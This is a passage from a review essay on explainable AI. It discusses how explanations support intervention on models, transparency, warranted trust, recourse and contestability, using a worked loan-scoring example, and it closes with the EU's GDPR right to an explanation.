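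A common choice for L is log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose a doctor edits the concepts for two X-rays. For the first, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so the loss falls from 0.916 to 0.223, a gain of 0.693. For the second, the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and the loss increases by 0.405. The mean gain is (0.693 − 0.405) / 2 = 0.144, so the model counts as intervenable on these two cases even though the doctor's edit made one of the predictions worse. If the model picks the more probable of two answers, a count of right and wrong answers would not reflect the second change, because the model still picks the correct answer at 0.6.

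The measure depends on who makes the edits. Laguna and colleagues note that the edited concepts may be true or may only reflect the user's beliefs. If a careless doctor marked fractures at random, the score could be negative even for a model that responded to every edit. A model that is nearly always right also has a low score, whoever edits it. If it already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, no edit can gain more than about 0.01. The measure therefore reflects how much corrections help, which differs from how much a person can change the output.

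*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests incorrect edits to a model's concepts as well as correct ones. When a model's predictions depended more strongly on its concepts, correct edits helped more and incorrect edits did more harm, so giving users more control also makes it easier for them to make a good answer worse.

Most neural networks have no layer of concepts to edit. Laguna and colleagues get around this by training a probe, a small additional model that estimates the concepts from the network's internal activations z. When a user enters corrected concepts c′, their method looks for new activations z′ that minimize

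λ × L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

where q is the probe, d is the distance between the old and new activations, and λ sets how much weight the corrected concepts get. In words, it searches for a small change to the network's internal state after which the probe would report what the user entered. The rest of the network then computes a new prediction from z′. The idea resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that the change occurs inside the model and not in its inputs.

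The method worked on images of animals without further training, but not on chest X-rays. The networks had to predict whether an X-ray showed any finding at all, with the dataset's 13 other labels as concepts, and correcting those labels did not improve the predictions. Laguna and colleagues suspect that the networks did not rely much on these concepts. After they fine-tuned the networks to make interventions more effective, corrections improved the predictions, and by more than in concept bottleneck models. The initial failure suggests that a doctor could correct a plausible list of findings from a probe even though the network's answer hardly depended on any of them.

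Later work has examined when corrections improve predictions and when they make them worse. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), one model's error on numerical tasks fell to almost zero as the researchers corrected all its concepts, because the model had found formulas close to the true relation between concepts and answers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting several concepts can increase a standard model's error. The estimated concepts also carry other information about the input, which the model may be using. If so, a doctor could replace a false value with a true one and get a worse prediction.

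These tests mostly simulate the user. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a "human intervention" experiment in which the researchers added one concept to each image's text description, taken from the class they already knew to be correct. Accuracy on the 20 most misclassified classes rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. A real user who needs the model's help doesn't know the correct class, so this gain is closer to an upper limit than to what she should expect.

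### Sixty actions, half of them mental

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. The doctors imagined using a system that recommends drug dosages, and the teachers imagined using one that places students in courses. Each participant saw a mock screen and thought aloud about what they would want to know and do. The buttons on the screen did not work, so participants described actions without carrying them out.

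Mansi and colleagues compiled 12 categories of information and 60 actions from the transcripts. Thirteen of the actions are interactions with the AI system, such as requesting more information. Seventeen are external, such as calling a pharmacist or talking to a student's family. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing the output with one's own knowledge, setting expectations or understanding the model. Mental actions made up about 82% of the instances in the interviews, with 2,190 compared with 270 external actions and 200 interactions.

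Much of the information participants wanted was not about the model. The category they mentioned most often was cross-references to sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards. The category with the most external actions was "pathways for system support", which covers how to get help or report an error and what happens afterward. One teacher, told that a system was 95% accurate, asked whether the students in the other 5% would know how to correct the mistake. She could not learn this from feature attributions. An explanation meant to support action may therefore need to include information from outside the model, such as a phone number to call for help.

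Mansi and colleagues argue that evaluations should include mental actions because users value them and because they shape what people do next. For example, a doctor who thinks of alternative treatments may prescribe a different drug. One participant, also a doctor, was less sure about calling a mental response an action. Asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, the participant answered, "I think I would trust the application more", and added, "I know that's not an active verb."

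The doctor's hesitation seems right. The catalogue's mental category combines things people decide to do, such as checking an output against a guideline, with effects the explanation has on them, such as frustration or increased trust. Checking is an action in the ordinary sense, even if nobody can see it, but it doesn't by itself change the system's output, operation or use. It becomes part of an intervention only when the doctor rejects the dosage or stops using the system.

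If a change of belief counts as an action, almost any explanation that someone understands supports action, and intervenability is no longer distinct from understandability. The lender could report that its letters prompted thousands of actions when applicants had only come to feel better about being refused. They might even feel in control of a decision that nobody at the lender was willing to reopen. Evaluators can still record mental actions, as Mansi and colleagues recommend, provided they report them separately, which the catalogue makes possible. But the catalogue can't show what people affected by a decision would do, since the study included no patients or students.

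### What a person needs in order to intervene

To intervene deliberately, a person needs relevant information, authority, time and a working channel for the intervention. An explanation supplies much of the information but contributes less to the other three.

| Condition | What the applicant with the missing year needs | What an explanation can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | The number of years the lender counted, and the knowledge that she can have it corrected | Yes, if it covers both |
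| Authority | A right to a correction, and someone at the lender who may change the decision | No, though it can state who has authority |
| Working channel | An office that handles her request, and a system that recalculates her score | No, though it can give directions |
| Time | Enough time to get proof from her employer before the decision becomes final | No, though a clear and early explanation saves time |

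An explanation has to give people the information they need for the intervention they want to make. Someone who wants to stop a process needs to know little more than where the button is, while the applicant needs to know the number of years in her file.

Authority to intervene comes from laws, contracts and an organization's rules. Hansen describes homes for people in need of care where sensors and cameras detect falls, and the provider, for liability reasons, does not let anyone switch them off. A resident may fully understand what the cameras record and still have no way to get an hour of privacy. Even formal permission may not be enough. Herrmann expects that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's output only if their organization backs them, for instance when they decide not to follow a maintenance request.

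A channel for corrections needs a person to receive them and a system that responds to them. Before fine-tuning, the chest X-ray networks of Laguna and colleagues lacked the second, because entering correct findings did not improve the result. On the human side, a help desk without access to the applicant's file is hardly better than no help desk.

How much time a person has to intervene depends on the setting. In interviews by Mansi and colleagues, one doctor wanted a reply to a medical question within 20 minutes, and a teacher said a correction would be useless if it took a semester. Organizations can also build in time for review. The 2025 guidance from the DSK suggests holding an AI system's output until a person has reviewed it, and setting a minimum wait before anyone can confirm it, so that reviewers don't just click through.

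Better tools can also make good use of limited time. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), users can correct a group of mutually exclusive concepts, such as "summer", "winter" and "mild", in one step. On a dataset of bird images, about 20 such group corrections brought nearly the same gain as 90 individual ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a rule for deciding which concept to check first:

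Priority = q × (1 − q) × (change in the output's probability) / (cost of checking)

A concept's score is q(1 − q) times the change in the output, where q is the model's probability that the concept is present, and the change is the difference between the output's probability with the concept present and with it absent. Suppose the model is undecided about a fracture (q = 0.5), which would change the output by 0.3, and almost certain there is fluid in the lungs (q = 0.95), which would change it by 0.8. The scores are 0.075 and 0.038, so the doctor should check for the fracture first if both checks take the same time. If checking for the fracture takes ten minutes and checking for fluid takes four, the doctor should check for fluid first, because the scores per minute are 0.0075 for the fracture and 0.0095 for fluid.

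People often leave a control unused even when it works and they are allowed to use it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could edit a model's concepts. The odds of an edit were about five times higher when the model had detected a concept wrongly than when it had detected it correctly. But according to the fitted statistical model, a typical participant intervened in only about one in eight of the trials with a wrong concept, or about one in three when participants who never intervened were excluded. These numbers don't distinguish people who overlooked the errors from people who noticed them and thought a correction wasn't worth the effort. A clearer explanation might help people notice errors, but it would do little for those who saw no point in correcting them.

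## Transparency and trust as goals of explanation

People use the words "transparency" and "trust" in several senses, some of which have little to do with understanding. Both goals may still seem to belong under understandability, because neither requires that a recipient be able to change anything. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (2017), Nunes and Jannach reviewed 217 studies of systems that give advice, from medical expert systems to product recommenders, and found that transparency is the purpose researchers name most often.

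### Three senses of transparency

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes transparency frameworks under which an organization states what its AI system is for, how it turned that aim into technical specifications, and how well the system meets them, including any biases. The organization doesn't have to explain the system's inner workings. The lender could comply by publishing how many of its borrowers repay and how often it refuses people from different groups. Buijsman points out that this information helps people object to a system as a whole but not to a single decision. The refused applicant, for example, would still not know why she got 17 points.

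Transparency can also mean the insight that a recipient gains. Disclosure does not guarantee this insight, since a patient who received every weight of the mammogram network would understand no more than before. Conversely, a lender can keep its formula secret and still teach the applicant something true about it by telling her that one more year in work would have been enough. Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, argues that a system can be explainable without being transparent, and that people who treat the two as the same face dilemmas that seem unsolvable, such as having to choose between a model's performance and its transparency.

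Finally, a system can seem transparent without being transparent. Nunes and Jannach separate transparency, which means giving people information to understand how a system reasons, from perceived transparency, which means that people see the system as exposing its inner workings. The information may not match how the system works. If the lender sent the applicant a neat chart of attributions from some other model, she might still rate the lender as very transparent. Questionnaires were the most common way to evaluate explanations in the studies that Nunes and Jannach reviewed, and a questionnaire about transparency measures perceived transparency.

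Of insight, disclosure and perceived transparency, only insight fully belongs under understandability. Disclosure is a means to understanding, but sometimes it is a means to intervention instead, as when a lender publishes the address of its complaints office. Perceived transparency is an impression that may be false, as may the subjective understanding that Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish from objective understanding.

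### Goals on different levels

Nunes and Jannach object to flat lists of purposes because such lists make the purposes look independent of one another. They instead arrange the objectives of explanation on three levels.

| Level | What it contains | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder goals | What someone ultimately wants from the system | Users accept its suggestions, keep using it, learn about the domain, make better decisions |
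| User-perceived quality factors | How the system comes across to its users | Trust, confidence, perceived transparency, usefulness, ease of use, enjoyment, scrutability (it takes and uses feedback) |
| Explanation purposes | What the explanation itself should do | Transparency, effectiveness, efficiency, persuasiveness |

Transparency is on the bottom level and trust is on the middle one. A designer can include the lender's arithmetic in the letter, but whether the applicant trusts it also depends on the applicant. The lender may not care about trust as such. Nunes and Jannach write that for the provider of a system, trust is "usually not even the ultimate goal", since the provider may ultimately want people to keep using the system.

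Read from the bottom up, the levels suggest a chain in which the letter makes the formula clear, so the applicant trusts the lender and applies again next year. But persuasiveness is also on the bottom level, and an explanation written to convince can start the same chain by producing trust without any understanding. Nunes and Jannach define persuasiveness as giving information to convince users that a suggestion is appropriate, whereas effectiveness means giving information that lets them assess whether it is.

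### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, distinguish trust, reliance and trustworthiness, which writers on AI often confuse. Trust is an attitude toward a system. Reliance is a decision or action that takes the system's output into account. Trustworthiness is a property of the system that justifies trusting it. Trust matters only where there is some risk. A loan officer trusts the formula if she expects it to pick good borrowers, even though the lender loses money when it picks bad ones. She relies on it when she refuses the applicant because of the 17 points, and she might do that without trusting it, only because her manager insists.

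The confusion between trust and trustworthiness also appears in lists of goals for explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe "trustworthiness", the first of their nine goals, as confidence that a model will act as intended. Visser and colleagues point out that this describes trust. A lender could achieve it by changing people's minds without changing the model.

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, offer a definition of trustworthiness that gives explanations a role. A system is trustworthy to a person in a context if and only if

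(a) it works properly in that context, and

(b) the person would be justified in believing (a), if she came to believe it.

The second condition makes trustworthiness relative to a person. A new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who knows it in detail but not to his friend, an oncologist who doesn't know how it works. An accurate explanation could make it trustworthy to her without changing the system, because it would give her the justification she lacks. "Works properly" is deliberately vague and includes more than meeting the specification. For example, a hiring system has to be fair even if its specification doesn't mention fairness.

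Trust is warranted if it rests on evidence that the system is trustworthy. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives a causal test for this, which *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) describes as varying a system's trustworthiness and seeing whether people's trust changes with it. If the lender secretly replaced the formula with a random number generator and the loan officer went on trusting the scores, her trust would be unwarranted. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* names two possible causes of warranted trust. The first is the system's reasoning, which someone has to explain so that the user can see that it makes sense. The second is the system's behavior, for example in a good evaluation, which requires no explanation of how the system works.

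### The argument from understanding to trust

Kästner and colleagues quote many papers that more or less take for granted that explanations increase trust.

1. The explanation is accurate.
2. The recipient comes to understand the system, or one of its decisions, through the explanation.
3. This understanding lets her judge whether the system works properly.
4. Her judgment is favorable.
5. A favorable judgment increases her trust.

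Each premise can fail. The first fails when an explanation is inaccurate or unreliable. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics, found that researchers rarely discuss this possibility. The second fails when an explanation is too technical for its reader. The third fails when the applicant can follow every step from her income, debt and years in work to 17 points but does not know whether people with 17 points tend to repay. The fourth fails when the explanation reveals a fault.

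The fifth fails if the recipient's trust is already as high as it can be, or if she distrusts the system for other reasons. Kästner and colleagues imagine an elderly person who knows that a navigation system is reliable but still doesn't trust it. They conclude that nobody should assume a general link between explanations and trust, which fits the mixed results of experiments.

### Explanations that should lower trust

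When the fourth premise fails, the explanation has often succeeded. Suppose a data scientist at the lender types a plus instead of a minus in the formula, so that debt raises the score. The applicant now gets 16 + 9 + 8 = 33 points and the loan. Her attributions include +1.6 for having more debt than average, and a loan officer who reads this should trust the formula less. An evaluator who checked only whether trust had increased would count the explanation as a failure.

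For this reason many authors ask for "appropriate" trust. Visser and colleagues say people should avoid both overtrust, relying on a system when it is wrong, and disuse, not relying on it when it is right. A general loss of trust does not achieve this. Suppose a system recommends the right decision in 90 of 100 cases, and an officer who used to follow every recommendation grows suspicious and overrides one in five at random. She now overrides 18 right recommendations and 2 wrong ones, so she gets 74 cases right instead of 90. She needs an explanation that helps her tell which ten recommendations are wrong.

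Visser and colleagues therefore suggest treating distrust as a separate dimension rather than as the low end of trust. In the psychological work they draw on, low trust is a lack of hope or confidence, while high distrust is active vigilance, and one person can have high trust and high distrust at once. An officer with both would use the formula every day and keep looking for its mistakes. This idea describes good professional practice rather well, but Visser and colleagues concede that psychologists have done little to test it.

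Ferrario and Loi define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. They argue that explanations do not justify a doctor in trusting an AI system more, because the doctor uses them mainly to check suspicious outputs, and checking is monitoring. But explanations may justify patients in placing more trust in the doctor and the system together, since a doctor who checks outputs catches errors. The conclusion about doctors depends heavily on the definition. If trust is a confident expectation, a doctor can check an output and come away trusting the system more. The conclusion about patients holds on either definition, so a designer has to specify whose trust an explanation should increase, and in whom or what.

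### Trust without understanding

Persuasion poses the opposite problem, because it can produce trust even when the second premise is false. The lender might write that "our advanced model carefully weighed your complete financial profile". The applicant learns nothing about her score, but she may feel reassured. Kästner and colleagues distinguish two motives for seeking trust. A company may want more people to use its product, whether or not the product deserves it, while a society may want people to trust technology that is reliable. The lender's letter serves the first motive, and would do so equally well if the formula were worthless.

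Not all trust without technical understanding is of this kind. Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, in *Social Explainability of AI*, observe that most of us board planes without knowing how they work or who is flying them, because we trust the system that regulates aviation. That trust can be warranted if regulators ground unsafe planes. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, similarly concludes that we should make the social and technical setting of AI trustworthy, not just the AI itself.

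### Trust on the basis of a track record

If a good record is enough for planes, it may be enough for AI systems. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) reviews and replies to four arguments that we can trust or acceptably use an AI system without explanations.

Robbins grants that high-stakes decisions call for explanations, but he argues that a person can use an explanation only if she knows which considerations are acceptable grounds for the decision. If she knows that, she could write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman gives four replies, and I think the clearest is that people can often evaluate a decision without being able to state rules for making it. We can tell whether someone drives well, or has recognized a cat for the right reasons, yet nobody managed to write down rules for either, which is why people turned to machine learning.

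London compares AI systems to medical treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and were right to, because it did work. Buijsman answers that treatments differ from decisions. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still explain why she prescribes it, namely that it has helped patients with similar symptoms. But this reason is itself a track record, and a loan officer could likewise say that she follows a system's score because it has predicted repayment well. Buijsman admits that we may value doctors more for their reliability than for their reasons, so London's argument partly holds.

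Durán and Jongsma defend a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer cannot say why the process is reliable. They also argue that explaining an opaque model leads to a regress, because we would need a reason to believe that the explanation tool describes the model correctly, and then a reason to believe that reason. Buijsman denies that the regress must start, because some explanations correctly describe at least part of what a model does. This is convincing for counterfactuals, since anyone with access to the lender's system can change three years to four and check that the score reaches 20. He makes the same claim about heat maps, but it is less convincing there because he also admits that people easily misread what the highlighted areas mean.

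Krishnan, too, relies on reliabilism and adds that other tools can serve the remaining purposes of explanations. For instance, developers can check a system's results for discrimination and detect unusual cases on which it is likely to fail. Buijsman accepts much of this but objects that we can learn little about a particular output from a system's general reliability. Suppose the lender's formula is right about 950 of 1,000 applicants. It could be right about 931 of 950 ordinary applicants and only 19 of 50 unusual ones, such as people who have just moved from abroad. A detector could flag the 50, but it couldn't show which 19 the formula had judged correctly. An explanation might, if the loan officer knows enough about lending to see where the reasoning goes wrong. As Buijsman says, whether explanations help people spot errors is partly an empirical question.

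In his later paper, he disputes an assumption behind several of these arguments, that a more accurate system leads to better decisions. Usually a person makes the decision with the system's advice. In one experiment he cites, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort with the more accurate one.

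These results show that accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would make up the difference. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods do little to improve reliance, but he hopes better ones will, citing a few studies with explanations made for the task. He also grants that if an opaque system improves decisions anyway, no one can object to it on grounds of outcomes. He ultimately requires that someone can explain the decision, which is possible even with an opaque system if it has the right role. At one health insurer, for example, a system pays out the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who judge them without its help. A person can therefore give reasons for every rejected claim.

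Philosophers still disagree about whether we can appropriately trust an AI system that can't be explained. Baron holds that we can if we have a sound inductive basis for doing so, while Fan holds that the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sides to some extent with Baron.

### Trust because explanation is hard

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, reverse the usual view that explanations lead to trust. They argue that people may need trust because explanations fail, which can happen even between honest, motivated parties who communicate perfectly and have knowledge in common.

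Their model treats explanation as a search. The explainer knows N concepts, including the one she has to explain, and shares K of the others with the recipient. She tries one concept after another until she hits on a shared one, from which she can build a bridge to the new idea. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

E(T) = N / (K + 1)

With 300 concepts, she needs about 27 attempts on average if 10 are shared, and fewer than 10 attempts if 30 are shared. Neither party knows K, the number of shared concepts, and each failure is a reason to think it is smaller than they had hoped. If they were unsure about K at the outset, the expected benefit of another attempt falls from the first failure onward. Once it no longer justifies the time another attempt takes, they should stop, even if the next concept would have worked. The recipient then has to reject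 the output or accept it on trust.

Truong and colleagues infer that more knowledgeable systems are harder to explain, because the expected number of attempts, E(T), grows with the number of concepts the explainer knows, N. This holds only if the number of shared concepts, K, stays the same. If the explainer knows twice as much and shares twice as much, the expected number of attempts hardly changes, at about 29 (600 / 21). The model also assumes that the explainer picks concepts blindly, whereas a real explainer can ask what the recipient already knows. But it makes the search easier than in life by letting the explainer move freely between any two concepts. The argument therefore shows that giving up can be rational, which is a weaker claim than the title's "inevitable".

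It also does not show that the trust that takes over is warranted. Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute, because a person who accepts something on trust cannot adapt it to a new case or properly pass it on. They also warn that language models can produce compelling but spurious explanations, and that people satisfied by these may ask for fewer explanations later. They propose that developers build, for each field, records of reliability that others can verify, a position close to that of the reliabilists.

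### Which kinds of trust belong under understandability

Warranted trust is a goal of explanation when the recipient understands the evidence for it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, accordingly asks for warranted trust among people who receive decisions and sets a separate aim for those who make them. A loan officer who reads the attributions and finds them sensible can assess the formula, which is one of the abilities that Speith and colleagues count as understanding. An officer who reads a careful study of the formula's error rate can also assess it, though she learns only how well it works. Much of the dispute over whether trust needs explanation is about which of these two kinds of information people need. A strict reliabilist would say that even a borrower who has never heard of the study can be justified in trusting the formula. That trust may be proper,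 but it isn't a reason to explain anything to her.

Trust sought for its own sake fits neither group. A lender that pursues it succeeds once applicants feel confident, even if they understand nothing about the formula and could not get a refusal changed. Trust can also hinder intervention, since an officer who trusts the score completely has no reason to look for cases she should override. Kästner and colleagues recommend that designers work on trustworthiness first. Designers have more control over it than over people's attitudes, and a trustworthy system that people distrust will usually do less harm than an untrustworthy one that they trust.

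## Accountability, recourse and contestability

The refused applicant may want the lender to answer for its decision, she may want to know how to get a loan next year, or she may want this refusal withdrawn. Writers on AI call these goals accountability, recourse and contestability. All three concern what people can do about a decision, but they don't fit equally well under intervenability. Contestability belongs there, although it depends heavily on information. Accountability belongs there only in part, and recourse mostly helps a person adapt to a system that stays as it is.

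### Answering for a decision

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and defend a decision, and another can impose consequences if the answer isn't good enough. A lender may have to answer to the applicant, a financial supervisor or a court, whose powers differ greatly. For example, the applicant can do little more than complain, but a supervisor may be able to fine the lender.

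The lender can answer the supervisor only if somebody there knows why the formula gave her 17 points, and the supervisor has to understand the answer well enough to judge it. Imposing consequences requires power, which an explanation cannot supply. If the supervisor understood every step of the formula but had no authority over lenders, the lender would have explained itself without being accountable. Conversely, a law could make lenders compensate everyone they wrongly refuse, whatever their reasons. Somebody would have to find out which refusals were wrong, but nobody would have to understand the formula.

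*Two Means to an End Goal* summarizes the account of accountability given by the European Commission's expert group on AI, which asks organizations to make their systems auditable, minimize and report harm, and offer redress. Audits and reports mainly produce knowledge, while redress requires someone with the power to grant it. Not every consequence changes the decision or the system behind it. For example, a fine punishes a lender but doesn't by itself reverse the refusal of a loan or change the formula behind it, though the lender may do both to avoid another fine.

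### Changing a past decision or a future one

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes between recourse, contestability and justification. Justification concerns whether an organization should be using a model at all.

| | Justification | Recourse | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at issue | Use of the model on everyone | A future decision about one person | A past decision about one person |
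| Who has to act | Developers and the organization, who must show that the model is reliable and fair | The person, who changes her situation | The person, who must point to an error |
| Starting assumption | The model needs defending | The decision was sound | The decision may be wrong |
| In the loan case | Does the formula pick good borrowers by fair means? | What would get her a loan next year? | Should the lender have refused her? |

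They define contestability as giving a decision subject information that can support her demand to have the decision revoked, which here includes having it reviewed or corrected, or having the procedure run again. The information must be compelling enough to trigger a review, which is a lower bar than overturning the decision. For example, a bank statement that contradicts the applicant's file would trigger a review, but the lender might overturn the refusal only after checking the statement and recalculating her score.

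The information also need not be an explanation. If the applicant learned that a model was very uncertain about her, she would have a reason to ask for a review without knowing anything about how the model works. For simplicity, Huang and Grote assume that the decision is fully automated. If a loan officer had the final say, the applicant would also need to know how the officer interpreted the score.

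This definition puts contestability closer to understandability than the word suggests. It covers the information a person needs to intervene, but treats authority, time and a working channel as background conditions. Huang and Grote chose it partly to work out which explanations designers should develop, and it suits that aim. But an applicant who has perfect evidence and nobody to send it to can't contest anything in the ordinary sense. Huang and Grote reject the broader account of Alfrink and colleagues, which includes the possibility of human intervention in the definition. For classifying the goals of explanations, it is better to define contestability as the ability to challenge a decision, which belongs under intervenability.

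With recourse, the applicant can raise her income, reapply and get a different output, but the formula and the original refusal stay the same. Huang and Grote note that organizations can also use recourse advice to steer people, for instance in their finances or education. Recourse still helps someone plan her life, because she learns that she can avoid another refusal and roughly how.

A counterfactual tells the applicant only roughly what to do, because it states what would have to be different and not how to bring that about. Huang and Grote report a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to recommend actions instead, using a causal model of how one change leads to others. Under the income counterfactual, the applicant needs 7.5 thousand more in income, but 4 thousand more would be enough if she used 1.75 thousand of it to pay off debt. Advice that treats income and debt as unrelated therefore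 overstates how much more she needs to earn.

### A refusal based on the wrong debt

Now suppose the lender's file is right about her income and her three years in work but lists a debt of 10 thousand when she owes only 5 thousand. Her correct score is 16 + 9 − 4 = 21, so the lender should have approved her.

According to the letter, she would have got the loan with an income of 47.5 thousand. This is correct given the formula and her file, but it gives no hint of the error. She may start looking for a better-paid job to get a loan she should already have been given. The attributions are hardly more helpful. Debt has the smallest, at −1.6, so she would check it last. With the correct debt, its attribution would have been −0.8 × (5 − 8) = +2.4, because she owes less than the average applicant. She could therefore detect the error from the minus sign, but only if she knew the average.

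| What the lender tells her | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|
| "You would have been approved with an income of 47.5" | No |
| Attributions of −6 for years in work, −4 for income and −1.6 for debt | Only if she also learns that the average debt is 8 |
| "You would have been approved with 3.75 less debt" | No, it sounds like advice to pay off most of what she owes |
| "You would have been approved with a debt of 6.25 or less" | Yes, because she owes 5 |
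| "We used an income of 40, three years in work and a debt of 10" | Yes |

The two statements about debt express the same counterfactual, one as a change and the other as a threshold, but only the threshold lets her compare the lender's figures with her own.

Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank denies Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show that her debt is too high relative to her income. A counterfactual that stated the limit would reveal the mistake, since she could work out that she was already below it. But such errors are more or less random, so the bank can't know in advance which counterfactual a customer needs. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should ask her to confirm her record instead. That works for clerical errors and outdated entries. But they also mention that the bank might have used the wrong formula to calculate her debt-to-income ratio.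 To catch this, Aisha would need to see the ratio as well as the debt and income figures used to calculate it.

A list of recorded inputs is the most useful thing the lender could send the applicant, although it barely counts as an explanation because it doesn't show how the lender arrived at 17 points. The attributions show something about the formula, but they would lead her away from the mistake.

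### Unfair grounds and exceptional cases

Counterfactuals can be more useful when the complaint is discrimination. Huang and Grote use the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. He needed the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he also had to show that he did badly because of his illness and that the illness didn't matter for the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same test result and counterfactual might have had no such evidence.

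Sometimes a counterfactual is enough to contest a decision, as when an applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he were white. But explanation methods may not produce that counterfactual, because they usually search for the smallest change that reverses a decision, which might be one more year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, since there is no settled measure of which change is smallest.

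They also point out that being white or being a man might make no difference on its own, even if being a white man would. An employer who wanted to rule out discrimination would therefore have to check combinations of characteristics. If each characteristic has one alternative, *n* characteristics give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations would help people understand decisions, contest them and do better next time. Huang and Grote show why a single counterfactual will seldom help a person both contest a decision and do better next time. Advice has to concern things she can change, but the grounds for a decision that law and morality forbid, such as race or age, are mostly things she can't. An employer can exploit this by choosing explanations that suit its interests, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh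 call "explanation hacking".

Counterfactuals about protected characteristics can also miss indirect discrimination, because they hold everything else fixed. The lender's formula doesn't use sex, so the applicant would also have scored 17 as a man. But if women in her country leave work to raise children more often than men, awarding three points for each year in work may still disadvantage women. Huang and Grote acknowledge this kind of discrimination in a note. Detecting it requires data on many applicants.

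A model can also be generally sound but wrong about one person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. Diet is a reasonable predictor because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. Even if the model is right 95% of the time, he can argue that he is probably among the other 5%. He can make this argument only if he knows about iron, anemia and thalassemia, and the hospital happens to give him the counterfactual about his diet. The hospital could choose that counterfactual deliberately only if it knew where its model goes wrong, in which case it could have fixed the model.

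### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose that decision subjects choose the counterfactuals themselves, by querying the model a limited number of times. Behm could have tested whether a better personality score would have got him an interview, and then whether a different race would have. This takes the choice away from the employer and lets the applicant use what only he knows about himself.

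The applicant whose debt was recorded wrongly would need only one query to find out that the lender had used the wrong figures. If she entered her real income of 40, three years in work and debt of 5, the system would approve her. But she might not think to enter her own details, because the obvious use of such a tool is to try out different ones.

The number of queries has to be limited because the answers can leak personal data or let someone reconstruct the model. Four exact scores would be enough to work out the model's formula, so the lender would probably return only "approved" or "refused". Huang and Grote grant that any limit makes a person less likely to find what she needs.

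People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows her own habits but not which of them are relevant. A good doctor asks the right questions, and the proposal includes case workers who would do the same, using their knowledge of the law, the field and earlier cases. Summaries of the features that most affect the model's output could also help people choose their queries.

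All of this costs money, and it may expose business secrets and help people game the system, which tends to be easier for those already well off. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is acceptable. Some critics of a right to explanation would rather have independent institutions check models, but Huang and Grote object that this removes the individual's part in the process. Researchers have studied interactive queries mainly for recourse, so it is uncertain how often people would find grounds for a challenge. It is more certain that counterfactuals alone are not a cheap way to make decisions contestable.

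### European law in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to obtain information and challenge decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to a copy of their data and, for such decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

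Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding in the way the articles are. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that the right exists. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

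The Court held that the main purpose of the information is to let a person express her view and contest the decision, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The firm must therefore explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. For a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a firm believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not impose a general rule denying access to trade secrets.

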